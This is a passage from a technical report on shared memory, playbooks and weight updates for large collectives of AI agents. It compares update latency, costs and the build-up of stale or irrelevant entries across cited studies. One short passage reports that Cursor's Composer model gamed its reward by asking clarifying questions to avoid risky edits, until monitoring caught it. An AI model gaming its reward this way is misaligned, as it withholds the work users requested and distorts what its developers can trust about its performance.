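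where d(z) and q(x) are the embeddings of the passage and the question. The language model then wrote its answer with the help of the passages that scored highest. With 400 million parameters, it answered 44.5% of the questions in a standard test correctly. A model with 11 billion parameters that relied on its weights alone answered 34.5%.

In 2023, two systems filled the store with agents' own experience. One was *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft and saves its skills as code. It used GPT-4 to write a program for a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, then ran the program and revised it in response to errors. Voyager added the program to its skill library only after a second copy of GPT-4 judged that the task had succeeded. It indexed each program by an embedding of a short description. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five most relevant programs,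 which new programs could call.

To see how much the library helped, Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With the library, it succeeded all 12 times, and the averages for each task were 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded 11 times, and the averages were 26 to 36 rounds.

The other system, *ExpeL* (2023), stores lessons in words. A language model compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and writes down what made the difference. It also reads batches of successful attempts and looks for what they have in common.

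Code is the most exact form for a lesson. A date-conversion function works the same way every time, and an instance can test it before saving it. But diagnosing intermittent test failures depends largely on judgements about what to check next, which are easier to put in words. A lesson in words is also shorter than a log and applies to more situations, though the model that wrote it may have misunderstood why the attempt succeeded. Raw logs avoid that risk because they only record what happened, and the reader interprets it.

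These forms work well together. An agent called *Mem2Evolve* stores lessons and the tools it creates, and uses the lessons to decide which tools to make. Across eight benchmarks it did 11.8% better than agents that learned only from lessons and 6.5% better than agents that only made tools.

A store can also organise its entries, as a wiki does. A page about payments could link to pages about invoices and log files, so that an instance that finds one can reach the others even if its query doesn't resemble them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two related designs. Graph stores connect entries by their relationships, while tree stores put summaries near the top and details further down.

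In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of organisation matters. They stored lessons from the same questions both as a flat list and as a tree that groups and summarises them. The tree did better on all four benchmarks. On ParseBench, a test of document understanding, the agent scored 67.3 with the tree, 52.2 with the flat list and 57.1 with no store, so the unorganised lessons made it worse.

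### Extracting first or storing first

Raw logs and extracted lessons also differ in when a model decides what matters. Yamanaka and colleagues write the choice as a pair of formulas. An agent finishes task T with an experience E. If it extracts first, it stores

M = f_T(E)

where f_T picks out whatever seems useful for T. If it stores first, it saves M = E, and an agent with a later task T′ computes f_T′(E) when it needs to. Any detail that T′ requires but f_T left out is lost from the first kind of store.

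The log of the failed payment, for example, might also show that the payment service took 40 seconds to respond. An agent recording a lesson about the date format has no reason to mention the delay. A week later, another instance is investigating why some tests fail only occasionally, and the delay would explain it. That instance can find the delay if the store contains raw logs, but not if it contains only lessons about dates.

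Yamanaka and colleagues tested the two approaches with questions about a company's internal rules. An agent could fetch documents 100 times in total and keep what it learned. When it saved only what the current question required, it often had to fetch the same document again and ran out of fetches sooner. It then had to rely on its notes and answered fewer questions correctly. When it saved whole documents, it could reuse them for later questions.

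The test makes extraction look worse than it has to be, because a sensible agent would also save facts likely to matter later, as GitHub asks its agents to do. The researchers argue for storing more, and they work at Kioxia, which makes storage chips. Still, the problem is real, because no agent can foresee every later question.

Storing logs first and extracting lessons later also has drawbacks. Each instance that uses a log must read it and extract the lesson again, and the computation grows roughly with the square of the log's length. Yamanaka and colleagues suggest saving the model's KV cache for each log so that the model doesn't have to process the text again, but a different model generally can't use that cache. Raw logs may also contain passwords or customers' details, which a short lesson can leave out.

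Neither approach is enough when the lesson lies in a pattern across many episodes. An instance that reruns a failed test and sees it pass learns very little about the cause, but a hundred such logs may show that the test fails mainly when the server is busy. Yamanaka and colleagues compared two strategies in a simple gambling game with three options that paid out at random. One repeated an option after a win and switched after a loss, while the other kept an average for each option and usually chose the best. The second earned much more. Applying the second strategy to a shared store would require a search that finds all the relevant episodes and a way to combine them.

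A store can keep both short lessons for everyday use and the logs they came from, with each lesson linked to its logs. *ExpeL* keeps successful logs alongside its lessons, but uses them mainly as worked examples for similar tasks. An instance investigating the flaky tests would need to search the logs for something the instances that wrote them had not been looking for.

### Playbooks edited from experience

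A playbook avoids the search because every instance has all of it in context, but it is hard to revise as new lessons arrive. If a model rewrites the whole text after each task, it can delete most of the lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened with an earlier method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the text had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached with no such text. If ten thousand instances shared that playbook, all of them would lose the lessons after one bad rewrite.

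Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, edits separate items instead. Each item has an identifier, a short piece of advice and two counters, which record how often instances found it helpful or harmful. A model in the role of generator attempts a task and notes which items helped or misled it. A reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it, and a curator turns these into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then merges the changes into the playbook and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a framework for AI in Vietnamese education, puts each round into two equations, here with θ for the weights:

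P_{t+1} = Apply(P_t, Δ_t),  θ_{t+1} = θ_t

P_t is the playbook after t rounds and Δ_t is the set of edits. Because an edit changes only a few items, code can merge edits from many instances at once. But Zhang and colleagues made their edits one task at a time, so their results don't show how well merging works when thousands of instances write at the same time.

On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4. The same model played all three roles, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger teacher. ACE still reached 57.2 without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. Without the reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, the score was still 55.1, which suggests that most of the gain came from collecting and keeping detailed advice.

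The method depends on reliable feedback. When the model labeled terms in financial documents and updated its playbook as it went, without being shown the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. A coding agent gets frequent feedback from tests and error messages, so it is better placed to use the method than an agent whose mistakes are discovered weeks later.

Playbooks also tend to grow. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that the public ACE code only adds items and has no effective way to prune them, and had to cap the playbook at 100 items. In a collective that does many kinds of work, advice that helps with one kind of task can also do harm in another. *RIZZ* (2026) therefore keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for wider families of tasks and for all tasks. A lesson needs evidence from several groups before it moves to a wider playbook. The payment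 service's date format would stay in a narrow playbook, while a good debugging procedure might eventually move to the one for all tasks.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises instructions by searching among competing versions. It runs one version on a few tasks and collects the results, including text such as compiler errors. A language model reads these and proposes a rewrite. If the rewrite does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool of versions and tests it on a larger set of tasks.

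GEPA keeps every version that has the best score on at least one task, unless another version matches or beats it on every task. This preserves versions that are good at something unusual, which would be lost if GEPA always worked from the version with the highest average. GEPA picks the next version to revise at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads on, so a version that leads on six tasks is three times as likely to be chosen as one that leads on two. In tests on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best version.

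GEPA can also merge two versions that have improved different parts of a system, much as a collective might combine what separate groups have learned. Merging slightly improved results with GPT-4.1 Mini but worsened them with Qwen3 8B, and Agrawal and colleagues think the timing of the merges may be the reason.

Agrawal and colleagues found that the better methods in their tests tended to produce shorter instructions, while Zhang and colleagues argue that short instructions leave out details that agents need. On AppWorld, ACE scored 59.4 and GEPA 46.4. But Zhang and colleagues also say that tasks like those in HotpotQA, which involve combining facts from several documents, often need only brief guidance. Qwen3 8B's largest gain from GEPA was on HotpotQA, where its score rose from 42.3% to 62.3%. The right length seems to depend on the task, since a general debugging procedure fits into a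 short text but describing the quirks of 50 outside services takes a longer one.

### Stores shared by different agents

Most of these systems let one agent learn from its own past, but Multi-Agent Transactive Memory is a store for a population of agents built on different models. Kim and colleagues had 35 to 37 agents contribute logs of successful attempts and 34 agents retrieve them. They tested the store on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

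The store indexes each step in a log. The key is an embedding of the task, the previous five steps and what the agent could see at that point, and the value is the next five steps. An agent that gets stuck can search for others that were in a similar position and see what they did next. For example, a coding agent whose payment had just failed could find the point in another agent's log where the same error appeared, followed by the corrected date.

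On ALFWorld, the store raised the share of successful attempts from 47% to 55%. Kim and colleagues then added a second stage that reorders the search results by how much they are likely to help. To train it, they stopped agents partway through tasks, gave each agent one retrieved piece and compared the outcome with that of an attempt without help. The best version of this stage raised success to 64%. On WebArena, the store raised success from 18% to 20%, or two more of the 88 test tasks, and the second stage brought no further gain. The second stage had only 290 training examples for WebArena, compared with 3,550 for ALFWorld.

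Three contributors supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, mostly before the other agents began to add anything. Yet the other agents' logs made up almost a third of what the search retrieved, about 23 times their share of the store. Agents gained from the logs of weaker agents as well as stronger ones. Logs from other types of task also helped. With the second stage in place, agents succeeded 60% of the time when they could retrieve only logs from other types of task, and 65% when they could retrieve any log.

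The test tasks were new, but some took place in rooms or on websites similar to those in the stored logs. The results therefore show that agents can reuse experience in familiar surroundings. Many coding agents need to do this when they work on the same projects every day.

EpiCon adds images to the store and tests whether one agent's lessons can improve another's. Zeng and colleagues used two harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness. A harness is the code around a language model that turns it into an agent. The language model's weights stay fixed, and two small models, each with 2 billion parameters, manage the store. One revises lessons together with the parts of images that support them, and determines whether an agent should see those images. The other arranges the lessons in a tree. When an agent has a new question, an embedding search finds candidate lessons, and the second model reads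 them and selects which to pass on. It can also select none, which avoids the problem of a search that always returns something.

In one set of tests, agents gained about as much from a store built by a different agent or with a different model as from one they had built themselves. Codex, running the model Qwen3.8-27B, built a store from 1,000 questions. DeepSeek-Harness, running the same model, scored 4.2 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks with this store than with none, while a store it had built itself gave a gain of about 3 points. When Codex switched to another model, Gemma4-31B, the old store raised its score by 3.2 points and a new one built with Gemma raised it by about 4.2.

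Another test measured whether an agent benefits when a second agent adds to its store. One harness built a store from 1,000 questions, the other expanded it with 1,000 more, and the first then used the expanded store. Codex gained 2.1 points on average and DeepSeek-Harness gained 3.2. The abstract reports a gain of 2.6 points, which appears to be the average of the two.

These gains are harder to interpret. More than half of Codex's gain came from one benchmark, MP-DocVQA, where its score rose from 66.1 to 80.3. Codex had scored 79.5 on it with no store, so the second agent's lessons mostly reversed a drop that the original store had caused. The same lessons lowered Codex's score on ParseBench from 63.4 to 58.9. The expanded store also drew on twice as many questions, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test a store for which the first agent had answered the extra 1,000 itself. The gains may therefore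 come from more experience rather than from a second contributor.

### What a store allows that weights do not

A weight update works only for the model that received it. An adapter's matrices fit the layers of one model, so if the company moves to a new model, it has to train the lessons in again. Text and code don't have this limit. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all 12 attempts at the four Minecraft tasks. With the library, it succeeded four times. Zeng and colleagues also used EpiCon's store to raise GPT-5.6-Luna's scores on all four benchmarks they tried, without retraining the models that manage the store.

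A playbook can lose some of its value when a different model uses it. Instructions that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, while instructions developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself improved it by 12.2. A playbook partly makes up for the weaknesses of the model it was developed with, and another model may have different weaknesses.

People can also read the entries in a store and remove the ones they don't want. Lewis and colleagues updated their system's knowledge by replacing its collection of Wikipedia passages, without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a store people can read and edit could help companies comply with privacy laws or let experts remove incorrect advice. In Multi-Agent Transactive Memory, an operator can trace each piece of a log to the agent that produced it, and so could delete everything contributed by an agent found to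 be faulty.

Deletion is simple only while each lesson exists in one place. If a model uses an agent's log containing a customer's address to write a lesson, and another model works that lesson into a summary, deleting the log leaves the lesson and the summary unchanged. Unlike a model's weights, EpiCon's lessons keep references to their sources, which an operator can use to find the texts that need to be checked.

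## Update latency and cost: when a lesson is worth training in

A lesson helps the other instances only if it reaches them while it is still true. Update latency is the time from one instance's discovery until other instances act on it. It is the sum of five delays:

T = t_notice + t_write + t_check + t_spread + t_use

Writing and spreading were introduced earlier. Noticing means recognising that an episode contains a lesson, and checking means testing the written lesson. The last delay ends when an instance with a relevant task acts on the lesson.

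A coding agent notices a failed payment at once, because the service returns an error. Users' reactions take longer to arrive. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor usually gets them within an hour of an edit suggested by its Composer model. They expect the wait to grow as agents take on longer tasks and users check the results only every few hours. This delay affects both shared memory and weight updates, because a lesson has to be noticed before it can be stored or trained in.

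### Weight updates: two hours to several months

Cursor retrains two models on data from live use and has published how long each cycle takes. The Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. For Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks, a cycle took about five hours in March 2026.

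The short cycles depend on heavy use. In two hours, Tab handles about 33 million requests, while the ten thousand coding agents in the running example would complete about 83,000 tasks. Cursor also has a technical reason to update quickly, because its training method assumes that the data came from the same version of the model that is being updated. After each update the old data no longer meets that condition, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data before it updates the model again.

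A two-hour cycle doesn't mean that every lesson spreads in two hours. Tab mainly learns when to make a suggestion. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Millions of requests a day provide evidence about this one habit. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

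The payment service's new date format might appear in only three episodes per five-hour cycle. At that rate, it would take 20 hours to reach the dozen exposures that Tan and colleagues' adapter needed to learn most of a two-digit code, unless engineers found the episodes and repeated them in training. Composer's training signal is also noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to see any progress.

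Developers can also keep checking a new version after they deploy it. Composer once learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, then changed the reward.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers gave users a new model only in a named release every few months. Yamanaka and colleagues argue that learning on the fly through the weights would need impractically fast and expensive updates. Cursor's experience weakens that argument for companies that pool feedback from many users, though five hours is still too long for an instance that needs the lesson in its next task.

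### Stores: seconds to never

An instance can write an entry in seconds. In a system like GitHub's, the entry is then available to the next session on the same project. An agent in the running example does 100 tasks a day, or one about every 14 minutes, so on average it will start its next session about seven minutes after the entry is written. It could get the entry sooner by searching the store during its current task.

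Reviewing entries before sharing them makes a store slower. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and stored notes and revises the notes. Anthropic also uses dreaming to correct mistakes. If a collective shares only reviewed lessons and runs the review every night, a lesson learned at a random time of day waits 12 hours on average. The collective can share urgent lessons immediately and review them later, but errors then spread just as fast.

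The following ranges are rough, and the ones for weight updates assume that training picks up the lesson.

| Delay | Weight update | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seconds for an error message, hours for a user's verdict | The same |
| Write | Under an hour to weeks | Seconds, or up to a day with a nightly review |
| Check | Under an hour to weeks | Seconds for a quick test, or part of the nightly review |
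| Spread | Minutes to months, depending on the release schedule | Seconds to minutes |
| Use | The next relevant task | The next relevant task in which the instance retrieves the entry and follows it |
| Typical total | Two hours to several months | Under a minute to about a day, but some entries never arrive |

### How much of a lesson's life remains

If a lesson stays true for time L and takes time T to spread, the share of its life in which other instances can use it is

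1 − T/L

when T is less than L, and zero otherwise. The formula assumes that the tasks that need the lesson arrive at a steady rate. A date format that lasts seven days, or 168 hours, gives these results:

| Time to spread | Share of the seven days captured |
|---|---|
| One hour | 99% |
| Five hours | 97% |
| One day | 86% |
| One month | 0% |

Most facts don't have a fixed expiry date. If the payment service is equally likely to change its format on any given day, and formats last seven days on average, the captured share is e^(−T/L). With a one-day delay, the share hardly changes, at 87%, and with a one-month delay it rises only to about 1%. By contrast, a debugging procedure that stays useful for three years keeps 97% of its value after a one-month delay.

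Update speed therefore matters little for lasting skills. Even for a fact that is useful for only seven days, a five-hour training cycle loses little compared with a store. The store has a large advantage only when the lesson is very short-lived or the company retrains rarely.

Latency also delays the removal of outdated lessons. With monthly updates, a fact that holds for only seven days can enter the weights after it has stopped being true and stay there for another month.

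### When the right entry goes unused

The formula assumes that every instance uses the lesson once it arrives. If instances use it in only a fraction a of the tasks that need it, the captured share is a(1 − T/L). The fraction a can be low for external memory stores.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) measured this with ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Their main test presents 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes back several times after gaps, always with a new grid, so an agent can't repeat an old answer. The agent has a budget of 16 points per puzzle and loses one for each worked example it requests and each wrong answer. It loses all 16 if it doesn't solve the puzzle, and none if it remembers the rule and applies it correctly.

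The model GLM-5.3 Flash, running in a harness called prime-agent, stored a rule in words for each of the 25 tasks. At the start of each session, before the agent saw the puzzle, the harness selected and loaded at most six entries. On 154 occasions the agent met a puzzle whose rule was already stored, but the harness had loaded that rule in only 40 of them, or 26%.

When the agent had the rule, it solved all 40 puzzles and used 10.6% of its budget. Without the rule, it solved 108 of the other 114 and used 23.7%, about the same as a version whose memory Lenton and colleagues wiped before every puzzle. The agent could also search the store itself, and did so on 43 of the 154 puzzles, but these searches evidently didn't make up for the missing rules.

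Other combinations of model and harness failed at different stages. GPT-6 Luna, also in prime-agent, had to mark entries as global for later sessions to read them, but it marked none in 600 sessions. The openclaw harness reviewed its notes every hour but never moved one into the file that every session reads. Moving a note required three recalls and three different queries from the agent's own searches. Most of those searches failed because of how the researchers set up the harness, though a shorter run with working search didn't move any notes either. A third harness, hermes-agent, loaded its skills on almost every return, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce what the agent spent.

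These failures were largely fixable. GLM could already write useful entries, but it needed to be told what to save and how to find it again. Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write each rule as a program, test it on the examples, save it for its task and run it when the task returned. In a later test on familiar puzzles, GLM spent 74% less with these instructions than the version with no memory, compared with 25% less without them.

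If a store delivers the new date format in an hour but instances use it in only 26% of the relevant tasks, the store captures 26% of the seven-day fact's value. A weight update that instances apply in 90% of those tasks would capture more, even if it took almost five days to arrive. GitHub's store should do better than 26% on a small project, where the latest entries may cover most of what an agent needs.

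An instance can also have the right entry in its context and not act on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user might agree on a refund amount in one session, change it in another, and in a third ask the agent to pay the refund without repeating the amount, so the agent has to get it from memory. Agents without memory failed all of these tasks in the main tests with GPT-4.1 mini.

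In 55 episodes of tasks that required an updated fact, an embedding search put the current value into GPT-4.1 mini's context. The agent used the value in 30 episodes and ignored it in 25, or 45%. The true share ignored is probably a little lower, because Mishra and Mishra counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's commands, and a person who checked 100 episodes found seven in which the agent had used the value in a different form.

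This seems to be mainly because the search returned both the old and new values, without dates to tell them apart. Agents sometimes picked the old value, averaged the two or asked the user. Stores that replaced old values avoided this. On updated facts, agents using embedding search succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and type of task. Success rates were 70% to 100% with a store that overwrote each fact and 80% to 100% with a summary that the system rewrote after each session.

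Most of the tests used models from 2025, but Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern on refunds. It succeeded 75% of the time with embedding search and every time with either store that replaced old values.

Agents sometimes have good reason not to act on what they remember. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the updated-refund tasks, even with full transcripts of earlier sessions. It quoted the right amount but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. Many companies would want an agent to ask for approval before paying a refund on that evidence.

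### What a store costs to use

A store adds two kinds of work to each task: finding entries and having the model read them. An exact embedding search takes time proportional to the number of entries. With a million entries and 1,000 numbers per embedding, each search takes a billion multiplications. The embeddings occupy about 4 gigabytes, so a machine that reads 100 gigabytes a second can go through them in 40 milliseconds. If every task in the running example added one entry, the store would reach 100 million entries after 100 days, and each search would take four seconds.

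An index that links similar entries avoids most of this work. In favourable cases, its search time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a store that grew from a million entries to a billion would take about 50% longer to search. Keyword search time depends mainly on how many entries contain the words in the query, so searches for rare error codes are fast. Either method can still return the wrong entry as the store grows.

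Running a language model to manage the store usually takes much longer than searching it. Zeng and colleagues trained small models to manage their store, and these spent 67% to 74% less time on memory operations than models the same size as the agents' own.

Mishra and Mishra measured what different kinds of memory cost, including the model calls that maintain them. These figures are for simple customer-support tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. The last column multiplies the extra cost by the million tasks that the collective in the running example completes each day.

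| Memory | Cost per session | Extra cost for a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00046 | – |
| Facts, overwritten when they change | $0.00066 | $200 |
| Embedding search | $0.00073 | $270 |
| Rewritten summary | $0.00095 | $490 |
| Facts plus embedding search | $0.00111 | $650 |
| Full transcripts | $0.00126 | $800 |

For each extra dollar, loading full transcripts improved success on the tasks that needed memory only a quarter to two-fifths as much as the best option in each field. Adding embedding search to the fact store raised the cost and worsened results on updated facts, because the search retrieved old values that the fact store had replaced. At these prices, any of the memory methods would pay for itself on a task worth a few cents, so differences in reliability matter more than differences in cost.

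More elaborate stores need more upkeep. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports that a structured wiki met 87% of the grading criteria on merger questions that required facts from several documents, compared with 73% for search alone. But maintaining such a wiki takes compute, and the wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

### When an update pays for itself

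A company pays for text in context every time a model reads it, but pays for training once per update. If n tasks a day each make m model calls that include k tokens of lessons, at a price of p per token, the daily cost is

D = n × m × k × p

If reading a text costs D dollars a day, an update that costs C dollars and replaces the text pays for itself after C/D days. Suppose a model reads a 2,000-token playbook once in each of a million tasks a day. At $1 per million tokens, this costs $2,000 a day, so a $20,000 update that replaces the playbook pays for itself in ten days. If only 100 tasks a day use the playbook, reading it costs $0.20 a day, and the update would take almost 274 years to pay for itself.

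The $20,000 is an assumption, and neither of Cursor's accounts gives the cost of an update. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the following prices for reading text in November 2026, including a much lower rate for text its servers have recently processed and cached. The table shows how long a $20,000 update would take to pay for itself at a million reads a day.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Time to pay | Cached price per million tokens | Time to pay with caching |
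|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 1.25 days | $0.20 | 50 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 2.5 days | $0.20 | 50 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | 5 days | $0.10 | 100 days |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | 100 days | $0.01 | 1,000 days |

These are the prices customers pay. A company that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity instead, which probably cost less per token, so an update would take longer to pay for itself.

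Caching suits a playbook because every task starts with the same text. Writing it to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Even if the company had to write the playbook's 2,000 tokens again every five minutes, this would add less than $3 a day with Opus 5.5. A retrieved entry benefits less because different tasks retrieve different entries, but the model can still reuse the cached copy within a task.

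Repeated model calls strengthen the case for training the playbook in. A coding agent calls the model after each command, and every call includes the earlier context. If a task takes 50 calls, a million tasks a day require 50 million readings of the playbook. With Opus 5.5, these would cost $400,000 a day at full price or $20,000 with caching, so even then the update would pay for itself in a day. If only 100 tasks a day use the playbook, the cached readings would cost about $3 a day, even if each task has to write the text to the cache again. The update would then take more than 18 years to pay for itself.

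The lesson also has to last long enough. The update saves money only between its arrival and the lesson's expiry, so it is worth running when

D × (L − T) > C

In the original example, the playbook costs $2,000 a day. If its contents expire after seven days and the update takes one day, the company saves $12,000 over the remaining six days, which is $8,000 less than the update costs.

Companies rarely need to run an update for one lesson, because the cost can be spread over many. Suppose ten new lessons a day are worth training in, and each costs $40 a day in context until the next update. If the company runs a $20,000 update every P days, the updates cost $20,000/P a day. An average of 5P lessons are waiting at any time, which adds $200P a day. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, at P = 10 days. The company then spends $4,000 a day, compared with $20,200 if it runs an update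 every day. Each update includes 100 lessons, so it costs $200 per lesson. Every lesson also needs its own training examples and tests, so the cost of an update would rise somewhat with the number of lessons.

A longer wait between updates also rules out training in short-lived facts, which have to stay in the store. The company can maintain the store more cheaply by doing the work offline. Anthropic halves its token prices for work that can wait, such as turning a day's logs into notes or training examples, but not for live sessions in its managed agent service.

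All these calculations depend on the company being able to delete the text after training, which is safe only if the model applies the lesson about as reliably without it. In Anthropic's pricing example, an hour's coding session with Opus 5.5 costs $0.58. Reading a 2,000-token playbook once adds $0.008, or $0.0004 with caching. If removing the playbook makes the agent fail in one more task out of ten, the saving disappears when each failure wastes more than eight minutes of such a session, or more than 25 seconds with caching. A company would therefore need to test the new model without the playbook before deleting it.

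Training can also bring benefits beyond saving on context. Lenton and colleagues trained an adapter for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, while the model worked through their puzzles, with GLM-5.3 Flash as the teacher. The training reduced Qwen's spending by 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on new ones, where none of the notes or stored programs produced a measurable saving. Qwen solved 18 of 100 new puzzles in the harness before training and 47 to 52 afterwards. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 in a simpler set-up without one. The result also depended on having a stronger model as the teacher, which adds to the cost of training.

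A specialised model can also be smaller. The head of Cursor's research on Composer told Sequoia Capital in an interview that the company devotes all of the model's capacity to software engineering inside Cursor. Cursor can therefore serve a smaller model, at what he said was about a tenth of the price of Claude Opus and other coding models. The saving comes from all of Composer's training rather than any one update, but it applies to every token the model processes.

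Of the two lessons in the running example, only the debugging procedure is worth an extra update. Suppose each task makes 50 calls. If the note about the date format has 40 tokens and 1,000 tasks a day need it, keeping it in context costs $0.40 a day at Opus 5.5's cached price, or $2.80 over its seven-day life. If the debugging procedure has 2,000 tokens and 200,000 tasks a day use it, keeping it in context costs $4,000 a day. If the next scheduled update is a month away, that adds up to $120,000, six times the cost of an extra update.

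## How wrong, stale and irrelevant lessons build up

The cost comparison assumed that the lessons in the store are right and that instances can find them. Both become harder to ensure as the store grows. The store in the running example gains a million entries a day, at one entry per task.

Researchers use the term "memory pollution" for the harm that bad entries do to later work. Irrelevant entries can push relevant ones out of the search results. Correct entries can go out of date. An instance can also write down a mistake, which later instances read, trust and write down again.

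### Irrelevant entries that outrank the right one

Suppose that exactly one entry in the store would help with a task, and that each of the others has a probability ε of scoring higher in the search. Let X_i be 1 if entry i outranks the right one and 0 if it doesn't. The average of each X_i is ε, so in a store of S entries the average number ahead of the right one is

E[Σ X_i] = ε(S − 1) ≈ εS

The table uses ε = 1 in 100,000. Its last column gives the chance that the right entry is among the five the search returns.

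| Entries in the store | Average number ahead of the right one | Chance of a place in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 3% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

A search that almost never fails with 100,000 entries is nearly useless with a million, and the shared memory of the collective in the example would grow from the first size to the second in a day.

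The average holds even if the entries' scores depend on one another, but the last column assumes that they don't. Both columns assume that ε stays the same as the store grows and that only one entry is useful. If instances record the date format again every time a payment fails, the number of useful entries grows with the store and at least one is likely to rank high, but the copies take places that other lessons could have filled. A company can reduce S by searching only part of the store, as GitHub does by keeping each entry within its repository.

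The probability ε depends heavily on what the other entries are about. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, built 50 travel-planning cases in which a fact, such as a traveller's preference, had changed and the agent had to act on the new version. The search returned three entries. With nothing added to the store, the agent adopted the new fact in 84% of cases. The researchers then added eight entries of one type at a time.

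| Eight added entries | Adoption with keyword search | Adoption with embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral entries that fit the task | 84% | 80% |
| Unrelated entries | 82% | 66% |
| Repeats of earlier history | 50% | 38% |
| Entries that conflict with the new fact | 34% | 40% |

When the store held conflicting entries, keyword search retrieved the new fact for the agent in only 34% of cases, but the agent used it in all of those. Embedding search retrieved it in 54% of cases, and the agent used it in 74% of those. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues grew a store from 3 entries to 135 without adding conflicts, and average adoption fell only from 51% to 45.5%.

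A few entries on the same subject can therefore do more damage than a hundred on other subjects. This is a problem for a collective because ten thousand instances doing similar work will write many near-duplicates. No search method works well in every case. When Ding and colleagues added more and more outdated values of a fact in four other datasets, adoption of the current value fell by 72 to 94 percentage points with keyword search but by only 4 to 12 with embeddings. In the travel cases, however, embeddings had done about as badly as keywords.

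Better embeddings would reduce ε, but no embedding model can rank every combination of entries correctly, as Weller and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). For example, if each embedding is a single number, multiplying three entries' numbers by the query's number can only rank the entries from highest to lowest or from lowest to highest. The top two can be the highest and middle entries or the middle and lowest, but never the highest and lowest.

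Longer embeddings allow more combinations but don't remove the limit. A table can record which entries are relevant to which queries, with a row for each query, a column for each entry, and +1 where the entry is relevant or −1 where it isn't. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns in it, and its sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with the same pluses and minuses. Embeddings of d numbers produce a table of scores whose rank is at most d. Scoring the relevant entries above the rest for every query requires d to be at least the sign rank minus one, and for every d there are tables whose sign rank is too high.

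To estimate where the limit starts to matter, Weller and colleagues adjusted the numbers in each embedding directly, without using an embedding model, to try to make every possible pair of entries the top two for some query. Extrapolating from small stores, they estimated that this stops working at about 500,000 entries with 512 numbers per embedding and about 250 million with 4,096. Real embedding models failed with far fewer entries. On a set of 50,000 short texts about what people like, leading models put fewer than 20% of the right answers in their top 100, while keyword search found most of them.

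The limit applies to retrieving combinations of entries, so it doesn't affect a task that needs only the date format. Even if each embedding has only two numbers, a query can always point in the same direction as one particular entry and rank it first. A task that needs both the date format and an unrelated rule about log files is more likely to run into the limit, but an instance can search for the two separately.

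Failures of this kind are hard to notice. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems at several points in simulated histories of 50 sessions. One system kept the raw history and searched it. With GPT-4o mini, its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. The drop was the same with the much newer GPT-6 Luna; even a stronger model can't use an entry that the search doesn't return.

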